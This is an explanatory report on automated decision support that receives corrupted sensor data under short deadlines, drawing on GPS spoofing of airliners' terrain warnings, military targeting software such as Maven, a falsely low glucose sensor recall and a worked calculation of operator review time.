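# Automated Decision Support with Corrupted Sensor Data and Little Time to Decide

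## What automated decision support does and where bad data enters

A decision support system is software that turns data into a warning, a classification or a recommended action, which a person may accept or reject. Pilots rely on these systems to avoid hitting the ground, and military staffs use them to pick out targets. The systems usually help, but they become dangerous when the sensor data are wrong and the person has only seconds or minutes to respond.

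In October 2023 Fadi Ramadan was about a minute from landing an Airbus A320 at Beirut when a recorded voice in the cockpit called "Terrain! Pull up! Pull up!" Pilots are trained to respond with full power and full back stick, and Ramadan was about to do so. But the runway lay straight ahead, and the instrument landing system, which uses radio signals from the ground, showed that the aircraft was in the right place. Someone was broadcasting fake GPS signals, which had given the warning computer a false position. Ramadan told the co-pilot to ignore the voice and landed with the alarm still sounding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel's 'GPS spoofing' tricks missiles, but also commercial airplanes, dating apps* (2024).

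Ramadan could check the command against the view and against a radio beam independent of GPS. In fog, Ramadan would have had only the beam. An analyst reviewing a proposed target on a screen may have neither kind of check.

### From sensor to action

Seven stages lie between the raw signal and the response. The last column of the table follows an imagined targeting case that Rosen and Anderson-Samways use to explain military decision support in their 2026 policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*.

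| Stage | What happens | Terrain warning | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A device measures something in the world | A GPS receiver calculates position from satellite signals | Satellites photograph a site; receivers pick up enemy communications |
| Data link | A channel carries the measurement to the computer | Wiring inside the aircraft | Networks, and databases where a record may sit for years |
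| Fusion | Software merges several measurements into one picture | Navigation computers combine GPS with motion sensors | Software ties images, intercepts and social media posts to one place |
| Classification | Software labels the picture | Position and flight path, set against a stored terrain map, indicate a collision | "Concealed vehicle formation" |
| Recommendation | Software proposes an action | "Pull up!" | A ranked target list, then pairings of aircraft and munition |
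| Operator | A person accepts or rejects the proposal | The pilot | An analyst, a military lawyer and a commander |
| Action | The decision takes effect | Full power, nose up | A strike |

Bad data can enter at any of the first three stages, and by the fifth they are no longer visible. A "Pull up!" warning sounds the same whether or not the mountain is there. In the memo's example, each entry on the target list carries a confidence, meaning the system's stated probability that its recommendation is right, but the software calculates it from the same data. If those data are false, the confidence can stay high while the recommendation goes wrong. Its calibration (the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right) then fails when the operator most needs it.

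### How the data go wrong

Corrupted input is sensor data that misstate the world. A one-line model covers the ordinary kinds:

z(t) = x(t − d) + b + n(t)

Here x is the true quantity, such as an aircraft's altitude, and z is the value the computer receives at time t. The term d is the delay, b is a constant error, and n is a random error that changes from one reading to the next.

The random term is **noise**. Averaging 100 independent readings cuts the random error to a tenth of that of a single reading, but collecting them takes time. Noise also affects images. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by the Air Force Times, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.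 These figures are too old to describe the current software, but they show how much a single average can mislead a commander about performance in poor conditions.

**Bias** is the constant part of the error, so averaging readings does not remove it. An altimeter set to the wrong air pressure will be off by the same few hundred feet on every reading. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that whole datasets can also be skewed by where sensors are available or by an enemy's deception.

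**Staleness** is delay in the data. An airliner covers about 250 metres a second, so a position ten seconds old is 2.5 kilometres out. Data about a building can stay accurate for years, until somebody changes the building. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children; other counts are higher. Satellite imagery had shown new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that reviewers with outdated information, and no comparison of old and new images, would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. The useful measure is decision age, which is how old the evidence is when the decision is made. It includes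 the delay in the data and any time then spent processing or reviewing them.

**Loss** means that no data arrives. Jamming is the hostile form, in which a transmitter drowns out the signal so that the receiver gets nothing usable. Information can also be lost in paperwork. US forces missed a note that identified one of their targets as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

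**Spoofing** means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The equation doesn't cover it, because the attacker chooses z. Jamming is usually easy to notice because the position disappears, but a spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position that looks normal. The effects of spoofing may also begin late and can persist after the false signal has stopped, according to a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pilots' guide reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026).

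Comparing one instrument with another, the natural defence against bad data, fails when both depend on the same source. A pilot who checks the map display against the autopilot, for example, may be comparing two systems that both rely on GPS. A false GPS position can reach the flight management computer, the inertial reference system, the weather radar, the clock, the data link and the terrain warning, according to a list from the pilots' organisation OpsGroup in RNT Foundation's *"PULL UP, PULL UP!" yet again* (2025). This is called common-cause failure. One cause makes several sensors wrong together, so their agreement proves little.

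Designers can use input validation, which tests data before the software uses them to make a recommendation. They can also define a degraded mode in advance, which sets out how people will work once they know that a sensor is unreliable. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt) quotes an airline pilot who told CNN that the cockpit version involves silencing the terrain alarms, disconnecting the clocks from GPS and navigating by ground stations "like it's the 1970s".

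### Showing a state or recommending an action

In July 2025, a Boeing 737 freighter was descending over the Mediterranean towards Tel Aviv when its crew received indications that two GPS units had failed, followed by a spoken warning, "Terrain! Terrain! Pull Up! Pull Up!" (AeroInside, *Supernova B738 near Tel Aviv on Jul 27th 2025*, 2025). The captain, who was over water in clear weather, continued and landed safely. The failure indication was a status display, which showed a condition that the crew had to interpret, while the spoken warning recommended an action. The status display was more useful here because it gave the captain a reason to doubt the warning.

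*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study of military software that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned, makes nearly the same distinction between descriptive and prescriptive output. A descriptive system labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a prescriptive one gives an 85% probability that the vehicle is an enemy tank and proposes long-range artillery. The prescriptive output includes the label and adds judgements about whose vehicle it is, whether it poses a threat and what to do about it. The user approves or refuses all of this as one item, which can reduce the whole decision to whether to trust the system.

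A status display is not always safer than a recommendation, because interpreting it takes time. A crew that really is flying at a hillside needs an order, such as a terrain warning. The Wall Street Journal article *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (2024) credits that warning with sharply reducing crashes. A recommendation saves time when the data are sound, but when the data are corrupt it hides the clues that might have exposed the fault.

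### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is relying too much on automated advice. It produces two kinds of error, a distinction that *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) takes from earlier research on medical software. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong advice. Industry officials told the Wall Street Journal that some airline crews have pulled up when there was nothing to avoid, although crews who do this are also following their training. In an error of omission, the operator misses a real problem because no alert sounded. Spoofing can cause this as well, since a false position over open sea may prevent the terrain map's warning from sounding as the aircraft flies towards a ridge.

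Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject correct automated advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing 290 people. In their reading, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied instead on their own mistaken judgement.

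False alarms push people from the first failure towards the second. Ramadan told the Los Angeles Times that pilots around the eastern Mediterranean now question terrain alerts and stop to troubleshoot them, even though a real alert demands an immediate response. This is understandable, but general suspicion doesn't make anyone better at telling true alerts from false ones. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such judgements, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they tell real signals from false ones) from their leaning towards yes or no. A warning to "be more sceptical" shifts the leaning, so fewer crews will obey a false alarm but more will ignore a true one. Raising sensitivity takes better evidence, such as a second source that the same fault cannot affect. The results of later experiments on reliance depended largely on when and how the operator got that evidence.

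### Where the deadline comes from

Bad data can make the advice wrong, and a short deadline leaves people little chance to notice. In a hypothetical example, a system gives wrong advice 20 times in 1,000. Reviewers with ten minutes and a second source catch 18 of the 20 errors, so two get through. With only ten seconds, they might catch only two, so 18 get through, nine times as many, even though the software is no worse. The time that matters is review time, the part of the available time in which a person can examine a recommendation and still change the action.

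More time alone doesn't help, though. The Minab reviewers that Semafor describes needed a newer picture and time to compare it with the old file. They could have spent another hour on that file alone and reached the same answer.

Some deadlines come from physics. If an aircraft is closing at 100 metres a second on a ridge three kilometres ahead, the crew has 30 seconds, and only earlier detection can give them more. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile is in the same position.

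Other deadlines come from an organisation that wants speed. The ICRC study lists faster decisions as a prominent reason militaries develop these tools, and cites estimates that hours of work could be cut to minutes, and minutes to seconds. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March 2026 that AI tools let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". There is good reason to hurry when the target is mobile, such as a launcher. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the analyst has to ask for new strike options because the target is about to leave. That reason doesn't apply to a building. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The ICRC points out that armed forces already recognise the opposite approach, "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian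 casualties.

Many real deadlines are partly physical and partly chosen. It helps to separate the two parts early, because an engineer has to design around the physical part, while a commander can change the rest.

### Where these systems are in use

GPS interference is now a routine problem in cockpits, affecting around 900 flights a day according to a tracking company that Hunt cites. In hospitals, bedside monitors turn heart rhythm and blood oxygen readings into alarms, and a loose finger probe can produce an alarming reading from a healthy patient. Air defence crews rely on software that combines successive radar returns and transponder replies into a track, which represents one moving object with an identity. A wrong identity can lead a crew to fire on its own side, as when an American cruiser shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024. The fighter's crew survived.

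The largest current example is Maven, which runs on software from Palantir. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, it draws on satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports, and the Pentagon gave it long-term status as a "program of record" in March 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets in that war and helped choose the weapons. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and a total of 13,000 within a month. Kahn and colleagues note that even before the Iran war, an American corps with twenty people on Maven had matched a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

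Accounts conflict on how long people look at each recommendation. According to early reports, human operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated suspected combatants as targets in Gaza, spent only seconds on each decision. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect and attribute the results instead to the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. On Iran, Feldstein calls the review windows "exceedingly small" but gives no figure. Semafor reports that Maven cut strike planning from hours or days to minutes, but doesn't specify how much of that time was human checking.

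The strike rate does not settle the question either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have nearly half an hour for each, and staff may have prepared many of the opening targets long before. Without logs of who opened which file and for how long, confident claims either way deserve little weight.

Maven's part in the Minab strike is also disputed. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). By late November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

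Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that only makes recommendations. They attribute the light scrutiny of these tools to an assumption that human judgement stays intact as long as a person authorises the strike.

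## Tracing a sensor fault through to the recommendation

Accident investigators work backwards from a crash to its cause. A designer has to work forwards, from each sensor to the harm it could do, because most of the dangerous paths through a system have not yet produced a crash to investigate. Engineers call the general method failure modes and effects analysis. For a decision support system it means answering four questions about every sensor:

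- How can its data be wrong?
- Which functions use the data?
- What does the recommendation become?
- What does the operator see?

The information shown to the operator matters as much as the wrong advice, because a failure message can reveal that a command is false, as one did for the freighter crew near Tel Aviv.

The hardest part of tracing a sensor fault is usually finding every function that uses the sensor. A GPS receiver, for example, supplies position, altitude and time. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which drew on 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, found that at least 16 essential aircraft systems depend on it. Each of the three outputs can be noisy, biased, stale, missing or faked, so there are up to 240 combinations of output, fault and system to check. There may be more, because IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, warned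 in *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) that interference was affecting systems that nobody had previously recognised as dependent on satellite navigation.

### From a false signal to "Pull up!"

A spoofing attack on GPS usually begins with jamming. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out with noise. The attacker then broadcasts imitation signals slightly stronger than the noise. The receiver searches for satellites, finds only the imitations and locks onto them.

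Receivers have a built-in integrity check that recalculates the position several times, leaving out a different satellite each time, to find one whose signal is inconsistent with the rest. This works well against a single broken satellite, but when all the signals are fake, they are consistent with one another, so the check doesn't detect a problem.

Military units spoof GPS to confuse drones and missiles, and they normally affect airliners only by accident. OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft. In the summer of 2024, most of the spoofed aircraft around Cyprus received a false position at Beirut airport, until the false position switched to Amman in late August. The false values spread from the receiver along separate paths.

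**Position** goes to the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along its route. Many of these computers select whichever source reports the best accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can report excellent accuracy. The computer may then reject correct readings from ground beacons, which could have exposed the error, because the beacons' stored locations seem too far from the aircraft's false position.

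**Altitude** goes to the terrain warning system, which has two parts. The basic part bounces radio waves off the ground below and does not use GPS. It remains reliable during spoofing, but it gives little notice of a steep ridge ahead. The enhanced part looks forward by placing the aircraft on a stored map of terrain and obstacles. In simplified form, it calculates

c = h − H(p)

where h is the aircraft's altitude, p is a position just ahead of it, H(p) is the height of the ground there, and c is the clearance. If c falls below a set margin, the system calls out a warning. Spoofing adds an altitude error e and a position error s:

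c′ = (h + e) − H(p + s)

Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 35,000 feet over ground 3,000 feet high, so its true clearance is 32,000 feet. If the receiver reports an altitude of 500 feet, the computer calculates a clearance of minus 2,500 feet and the crew hear "Pull up!" A false position will also trigger the warning if the aircraft is at 4,000 feet over the sea but the computer places it among 5,000-foot hills. The opposite errors, a reported altitude that is too high or a false position over the sea, can prevent the warning when the aircraft is flying towards real hills.

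Pilots often try to stop this by deselecting GPS in the flight management computer, which protects only the navigation position. Many believe it also protects the terrain warning, according to OPSGROUP, but the receiver still feeds the terrain computer. That computer can use inertial sensors as a backup for horizontal position but relies on GPS for altitude.

**Time** goes to the aircraft's clock, and from there to the data link that carries text messages between pilots and controllers. On one of the two networks in use, the ground system may reject messages because their timestamps look too old or are in the future. The aircraft may also reject a controller's message as invalid without showing the crew an error.

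Spoofing leaves scattered signs, such as a clock that jumps, an impossible wind reading or a map that slides sideways. But no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, according to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026). *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (Franklin, 2026) adds that crews may not know at first whether the problem is in their aircraft or in the airspace around them.

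### Why the warning can come hours later

Leaving the area gets the aircraft away from the false signal, but false data may stay on board. Every GPS satellite broadcasts a description of its own orbit, which the receiver needs in order to calculate a position. The receiver stores each description with an expiry time. OPSGROUP sets out a worst case that starts from this memory:

1. An aircraft is using satellites 1 to 10 when jamming breaks the connection.
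2. The spoofer imitates satellites 13 to 20, some of which are really below the horizon. The receiver stores false orbits for them, with timestamps a few hours in the future.
3. The aircraft flies out of range and the receiver finds satellites 1 to 10 again. Position and time both look right, so the crew reasonably conclude that GPS has recovered.
4. An hour or more later, some of the satellites that the spoofer imitated rise above the horizon. The receiver picks up their genuine signals but combines them with the false orbits, which have not expired.
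5. The integrity check can discard one bad satellite. As more of them rise and the good ones set, the bad satellites become the majority and the position goes wrong.

Most receivers then restart without wiping the stored orbits, so the problem returns. A full "cold" restart clears them.

A United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 may be a real example. The aircraft encountered spoofing early in the journey, and the positions it broadcast jumped about for the rest of the flight, whereas inertial navigation alone would have drifted smoothly. The pattern fits a receiver mixing good and bad satellite orbit data, although a flight track can't prove what was in the receiver's memory.

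The terrain computer can also retain false data, so maintenance staff may have to clear two memories. OPSGROUP found that the computer often works incorrectly after spoofing, even when GPS has returned. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation in London, told Hunt that better software should stop it from retaining spoofed information.

Most flights recover sooner than the worst case. *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats* (Berz, 2026) presented an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea, using an integrity code that aircraft broadcast with their position. The code runs from 0 (an uncertainty of more than 20 nautical miles) to 11 (7.5 metres or less) (EASA, 2026). About 74% of the flights were broadcasting a code of 7 or better once they left the affected area, but about 10%, or some 40 flights, were still at 0 when they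 reached the ocean.

The 74% may be too high, because a receiver at step 3 of the worst case would also broadcast a good code. In a separate sample of about 370,000 flights, *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, found that recovery from interference took more than 30 minutes in "a significant number of cases". IATA did not give the proportion.

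### Climb or ignore

Pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures, which for a terrain warning means climbing immediately. During spoofing, according to FAA slides, they must choose between ignoring the warning and carrying out the mandatory escape manoeuvre. The spoken warning may keep repeating, and they cannot mute it or turn it down.

An unnecessary climb is itself dangerous. An airliner at cruising altitude has little spare power, and some crews told OPSGROUP that their speed had fallen rapidly into the red band on the display, close to a stall. Passengers and cabin crew may not be wearing seat belts. Other aircraft may be directly above, and traffic alerts have lower priority than "Pull up!", so the crew may lose some of their protection against a collision as they climb. Berz ranks the sudden, uncoordinated climb as the most severe threat from GPS interference.

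A simple calculation shows when climbing is still the better bet. Let p be the probability that the warning is true, C the cost of hitting the ground and K the cost of an unnecessary climb. The crew should climb when

p × C > (1 − p) × K

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless climb, the crew should climb whenever the chance of a true warning is above about one in 1,000. If 199 of every 200 warnings in a region are false, the chance that the next one is true is one in 200, five times the threshold, so the crew should still climb. But a pilot who has heard dozens of false alarms there, and never a true one, will feel sure that the next is false too.

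That average covers very different situations. At 35,000 feet over the sea, p is practically zero and K is high because of the risk of a stall. In cloud among mountains, p may be far above one in 200. A blanket rule to obey every warning, or to ignore them all in a spoofing area, makes no use of what the crew know about where they are. But spoofing also makes that knowledge less reliable, because it shifts the map.

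The suspicion of terrain alerts that Ramadan described appears to be common. OPSGROUP reported that it is delaying crews' reactions, and that crews may treat genuine warnings from the unaffected basic system the same way. One description of "spoofing fatigue" was, "We see this all the time now, so we stop reporting." Other crews said they had missed various kinds of valid warnings among the false ones. OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* (2024) reported that many crews were switching off the look-ahead function. RNT Foundation reports that the FAA's pilots' guide lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects.

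All of this evidence comes from reports by crews and experts. Nobody in these accounts timed pilots' responses to true warnings before and after they had encountered spoofing, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, the mechanism is believable and the reports are consistent, so a designer should plan for habituation.

GPS interference can also contribute to a disaster when the crew has not ignored a true alarm. On 25 December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS near Grozny in Russia, and its pilots reported "pull up" warnings. Fog made it hard to land using beacons, and the pilots turned back after two failed attempts. The aircraft later lost its main flight controls and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks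 GPS interference, told Hunt that interference was not the primary cause but had prevented the landing. Faragher thought the aircraft would very probably have landed an hour earlier with working satellite navigation.

### What the interference figures count

Published figures for GPS interference look contradictory because they count different things. One widely repeated set comes from Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, in which Simon Innocent, a Honeywell manager, said that EASA had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and that the true number was believed to be 50 times higher. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) repeats the 6,000 figure but dates it to 2025, which is probably a mistake, since the original article gives 2024.

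| Source | Period | Thing counted | Figure | Counting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPSGROUP | 15 July to 15 August 2024 | Flights that met spoofing, worldwide | 41,000, or about 1,300 a day | Software looks for false positions in aircraft broadcasts |
| Hunt | Spring 2026 | Flights affected by GPS interference | About 900 a day | Estimate from Figuet's tracking company |
| IATA | 2025, provisional | GPS signal losses | 57.1 per 1,000 flights | Data recorded aboard participating airlines' aircraft |
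| Aviation Week | 2024 | Spoofing events reported by EASA | 6,000, with 25% during approach | Incident reports, as cited by Honeywell |
| Berz | December 2025 to May 2026 | Detected events, set against pilot reports | 2,152 spoofing, 11,251 jamming; 798 pilot reports | Automatic detection compared with reports |

IATA's rate has doubled since 2021, when it was 28.1 per 1,000 flights, but it rose only slightly between 2024 and 2025. It measures lost signals, which jamming causes. It would miss a receiver that accepts a false signal without first losing the real one, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. The difference between OPSGROUP's 1,300 flights a day and Hunt's 900 does not show that spoofing fell by a third, because Hunt's later figure covers interference in general and may reflect a different period of fighting.

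The timing of the growth in spoofing during 2024 is also uncertain. OPSGROUP's final report gives an average of 300 spoofed flights a day for the first half of the year and 1,500 by August, a fivefold rise. Its earlier article put the daily average at 200 for January to March and around 900 for the second quarter, which would mean that the number less than doubled over the summer. Both sources show a steep rise over the year.

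Pilots report only a small share of interference events. In Berz's monthly data they reported between 2.6% and 8.1%, or one event in every 12 to 38. Honeywell's factor of 50 is not far above that range. However, Berz's ratio combines jamming and spoofing, and the slides do not identify the airspace. February's jamming and spoofing counts are also identical to April's, which may be a copying error. Honeywell sells equipment to counter spoofing, and Innocent did not explain how the factor of 50 was derived.

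The share during approach is also uncertain because pilots are more likely to report an event that disrupts a landing than a clock error in mid-cruise. Approach accounts for a quarter of reported events but could account for a much smaller share of all events. Reporting rules will affect future counts too. EASA now accepts that airlines need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, but it still wants a report of every spoofing event. A fall in jamming reports may therefore mean only that airlines have stopped filing them.

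Automatic detection can also miss corrupted data. EASA looks for jamming by counting aircraft whose integrity code has dropped below an acceptable level, and for spoofing by finding jumps between positions that no aircraft could make. Neither test would catch a slow, plausible drift. On 25 November 2026, EASA's list for the previous 30 days named 49 affected regions of airspace. Ten of them showed signs of spoofing, which is a minimum because the tests would miss slow drift.

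The worldwide totals don't include how many false terrain warnings crews heard or what they did next. The closest figures come from one unnamed air traffic control centre, which logged 2,021 interference reports between January and July 2024 and classed 595 of them as spoofing. It recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight uncoordinated climbs due to spoofing. Controllers mostly learn of a warning when the crew mention it or the aircraft climbs, so even these figures are not enough to calculate the share of crews who obey.

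### What crews should do now

Current guidance is consistent on preparation and cross-checking but gives less detail on whether crews should obey the system's spoken instruction. EASA's July 2026 bulletin, which is not mandatory, gives separate advice for jamming and spoofing. For jamming, crews should verify their position without satellites, check that the ground beacons they need are available and be ready to switch to them. For spoofing, they should also compare GPS time with another clock, monitor the navigation system's estimate of its own uncertainty and listen closely to air traffic control. The bulletin refers crews to the aircraft manufacturer's instructions for dealing with the effects.

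Those instructions vary. OPSGROUP found some strict but unable to cover every case. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (February 2026) still listed common procedures for false terrain warnings as work for that year, to be led by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The wording for radio calls is also unsettled. EASA published "standard" phrases on 3 July and relabelled them "interim" in a correction on 22 July.

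The FAA's updated guide gives similar advice on cross-checking and recommends approaches that use ground equipment, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. Pilots should report interference to air traffic control immediately and file a written report after landing. ICAO's newest regional document, *Asia/Pacific Regional Guidance Material for Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2026), covers coordination and reporting. Version 1.0 was put forward for endorsement in August 2026.

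OPSGROUP gives the most specific advice on the dilemma. It says crews should agree before the flight how they will respond to each type of terrain warning. They should always obey the basic warnings at once, because these come from the radio altimeter, but they may switch off the look-ahead warning at cruising altitude if their airline's procedures allow it. Switching it off there is sensible, because a true alarm is least likely at that altitude and an unnecessary climb is especially dangerous. However, this relies on the crew remembering to switch the function back on before descending, and on their telling the two types of warning apart under stress, even though both can end in "Pull up".

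IFALPA's main addition is that ground crews should reset the aircraft's systems after every flight with suspected interference, to erase all the false data. IFALPA also warns that interference can corrupt the receiver for the instrument landing system, the radio beam that Ramadan used as an independent check at Beirut. It does not explain how, but many airliners house the GPS and landing-beam receivers in the same unit. Two signals from separate transmitters can still be affected by the same fault inside the aircraft, and finding that fault requires tracing the wiring.

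### A glucose sensor that reads falsely low

The same method works for a continuous glucose monitor, a device worn on the arm that measures sugar in the fluid under the skin and sends a reading to a phone every few minutes. People with diabetes use it to decide when to eat and how much insulin to take. Low glucose can quickly cause confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness, so the phone sounds an alarm when the reading falls too far.

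In November 2025 the manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low glucose readings. The US Food and Drug Administration then published an alert. By 14 November Abbott had reported 736 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide that might be connected with the fault. Fifty-seven of the injuries and none of the deaths were in the US. The fault affected about three million sensors in the US, all from one production line.

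Suppose a person's true glucose is 190 milligrams per decilitre, which is high, but the sensor reads 60, which is low. The alarm sounds, and the usual treatment is to eat sugar and delay insulin, both of which push the true level higher. If the sensor continues to read low, the person may repeat the treatment. Someone with type 1 diabetes who goes too long without enough insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Some insulin pumps also take readings directly from a sensor, so a false low can make the pump cut the dose without anyone deciding to.

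In the earlier equation, this is a negative bias. The screen shows a believable number, and the alarm works properly. A finger-prick test with a separate blood glucose meter can expose the error, and the FDA advised using one when a reading does not match symptoms or expectations. Replacing the sensor with another from the same production line is a much weaker check.

Time is less of an obstacle here than in the cockpit. A finger-prick takes about a minute, while the harm from a false low usually builds over hours. The person has time to check the reading but may see no reason to, especially since a true low needs quick treatment.

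The injury figures have the same weakness as the spoofing counts. The three million sensors are an American total, so the rate should use the 57 American injuries rather than the 736 worldwide. That gives about one injury for every 53,000 sensors, but it includes only injuries that somebody noticed, connected with the sensor and reported. A person who falls ill after hours of false readings may blame the diabetes itself.

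### Fault table for both examples

| Fault | Functions that use the data | What the recommendation becomes | What the operator sees | Check outside the fault's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS missing (jamming) | Navigation, look-ahead terrain warning | No look-ahead warning, even near a real ridge | Failure messages, usually at once | Ground beacons; basic terrain warning |
| GPS position false (spoofing) | Flight management, map, look-ahead terrain warning | A turn off the route; "Pull up!" over safe ground, or silence near a ridge | A map that slides, or one that looks normal | Controller's radar; view outside |
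| GPS altitude false (spoofing) | Look-ahead terrain warning | "Pull up!" at a safe height, or silence at a dangerous one | A spoken command; an odd altitude on the GPS page | Pressure altimeter; radio altimeter near the ground |
| GPS time false (spoofing) | Clock, data link | Controller's text instructions fail to arrive | A wrong clock, or nothing | Wristwatch; voice radio |
| False GPS data left in memory | All of the above | False commands an hour or more after the spoofing | GPS that seems to have recovered | Ground beacons in flight; full reset after landing |
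| Glucose reading falsely low, person decides | Phone display, low-glucose alarm | Eat sugar, delay insulin | A believable number and an alarm | Finger-prick test |
| Glucose reading falsely low, pump decides | Automatic insulin dosing | Pump cuts the dose | A low reading and less insulin delivered | Finger-prick test |

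## Working out how much time is left for review

Someone who doubts a glucose reading can do a finger-prick test in a minute, usually long before the harm is done. A ship's crew who doubt a radar track may have much less time than the clock suggests, because other steps use up most of it. Review time is what remains after those steps:

R = T − (t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄)

T is the time from when the danger comes within sensor range to when the harm occurs. The terms in brackets are the times needed to detect the danger (t₁), to process the data into an identification and a recommendation (t₂), to communicate the order (t₃) and for the action to take effect (t₄).

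For an approaching object, T is distance divided by speed. For other hazards, T has to be estimated with a model. *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (Prošek, Mavko and Čepin, 2009) used a computer simulation of a reactor to estimate how much time its operators would have to prevent core damage.

t₄ is easy to underestimate because it ends when the action has worked, not when somebody presses a button. EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic organisation, has guidelines for software that warns controllers, at most two minutes ahead, that two aircraft will get too close. Where the geometry allows, the warning must leave time for every step from the controller noticing the alert to the aircraft completing its manoeuvre. The controller has to understand the conflict, choose a solution and radio an instruction. The crew then have to hear it, accept it, read it back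 and change course.

Detection can also take longer than it seems to. In a scenario from Sherry (2025), airspeed sensors freeze intermittently, their readings disagree and the autopilot disconnects. The pilots then have to interpret a stream of error messages, but the trouble began earlier, when the first sensor froze.

### A worked case

Suppose a ship's radar can first detect an object 20 km away, approaching at 280 metres a second. The object will reach the ship in 20,000 ÷ 280, or about 71 seconds. If detection and identification take 25 seconds, the order takes 10 and the response takes 20, about 16 seconds remain for review.

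| Situation | Time until harm | Other steps | Left for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 71 s | 55 s | 16 s |
| Radar first sees the object at 17 km | 61 s | 55 s | 6 s |
| Object is 10% faster | 65 s | 55 s | 10 s |
| Two objects, identified together, ordered one after the other | 71 s | 65 s | 6 s for both |
| Two objects, identified and ordered one after the other | 71 s | 90 s | None; 19 s too late for the second |

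The 16 seconds are a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either one changes the result a lot. If the speed estimate is 10% too low, the actual review time is 40% shorter than calculated.

Corrupted input therefore affects the deadline as well as the recommendation. If the range on the screen is three seconds old, the object is 840 metres closer than it appears, and the crew have three seconds less than they think. Jamming can hide an object until it is near, and each kilometre of lost detection range shortens the review time by 3.6 seconds. If the radar first detects the object at 15.4 km, no time is left for review.

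A second object leaves less time for review when the crew has to handle a step one object at a time, and a test with a single target would not reveal this. For example, if the software identifies both objects together but one officer has to give both orders, the second order adds ten seconds and the two reviews must share the time left.

These proportions are realistic. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS *Mason*, told CBS in early 2024 that the ship could see Houthi missiles one to two minutes out, which left 9 to 15 seconds to decide. That is between 8% and 25% of the warning time, compared with 23% in the worked case. CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission* explains that crews must also choose which weapon to use, so those seconds have to cover more than a yes-or-no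 decision.

A designer should not use average times in the formula, because about half of all crews will be slower. In its guidance on what plant staff must do by hand during a fire, the US nuclear regulator, NRC, advises allowing extra time because people react differently to smoke, breathing equipment and time pressure, and because some teams work together better than others. If a slow crew needs 65 seconds for the other steps in the worked case, it has six seconds left for review.

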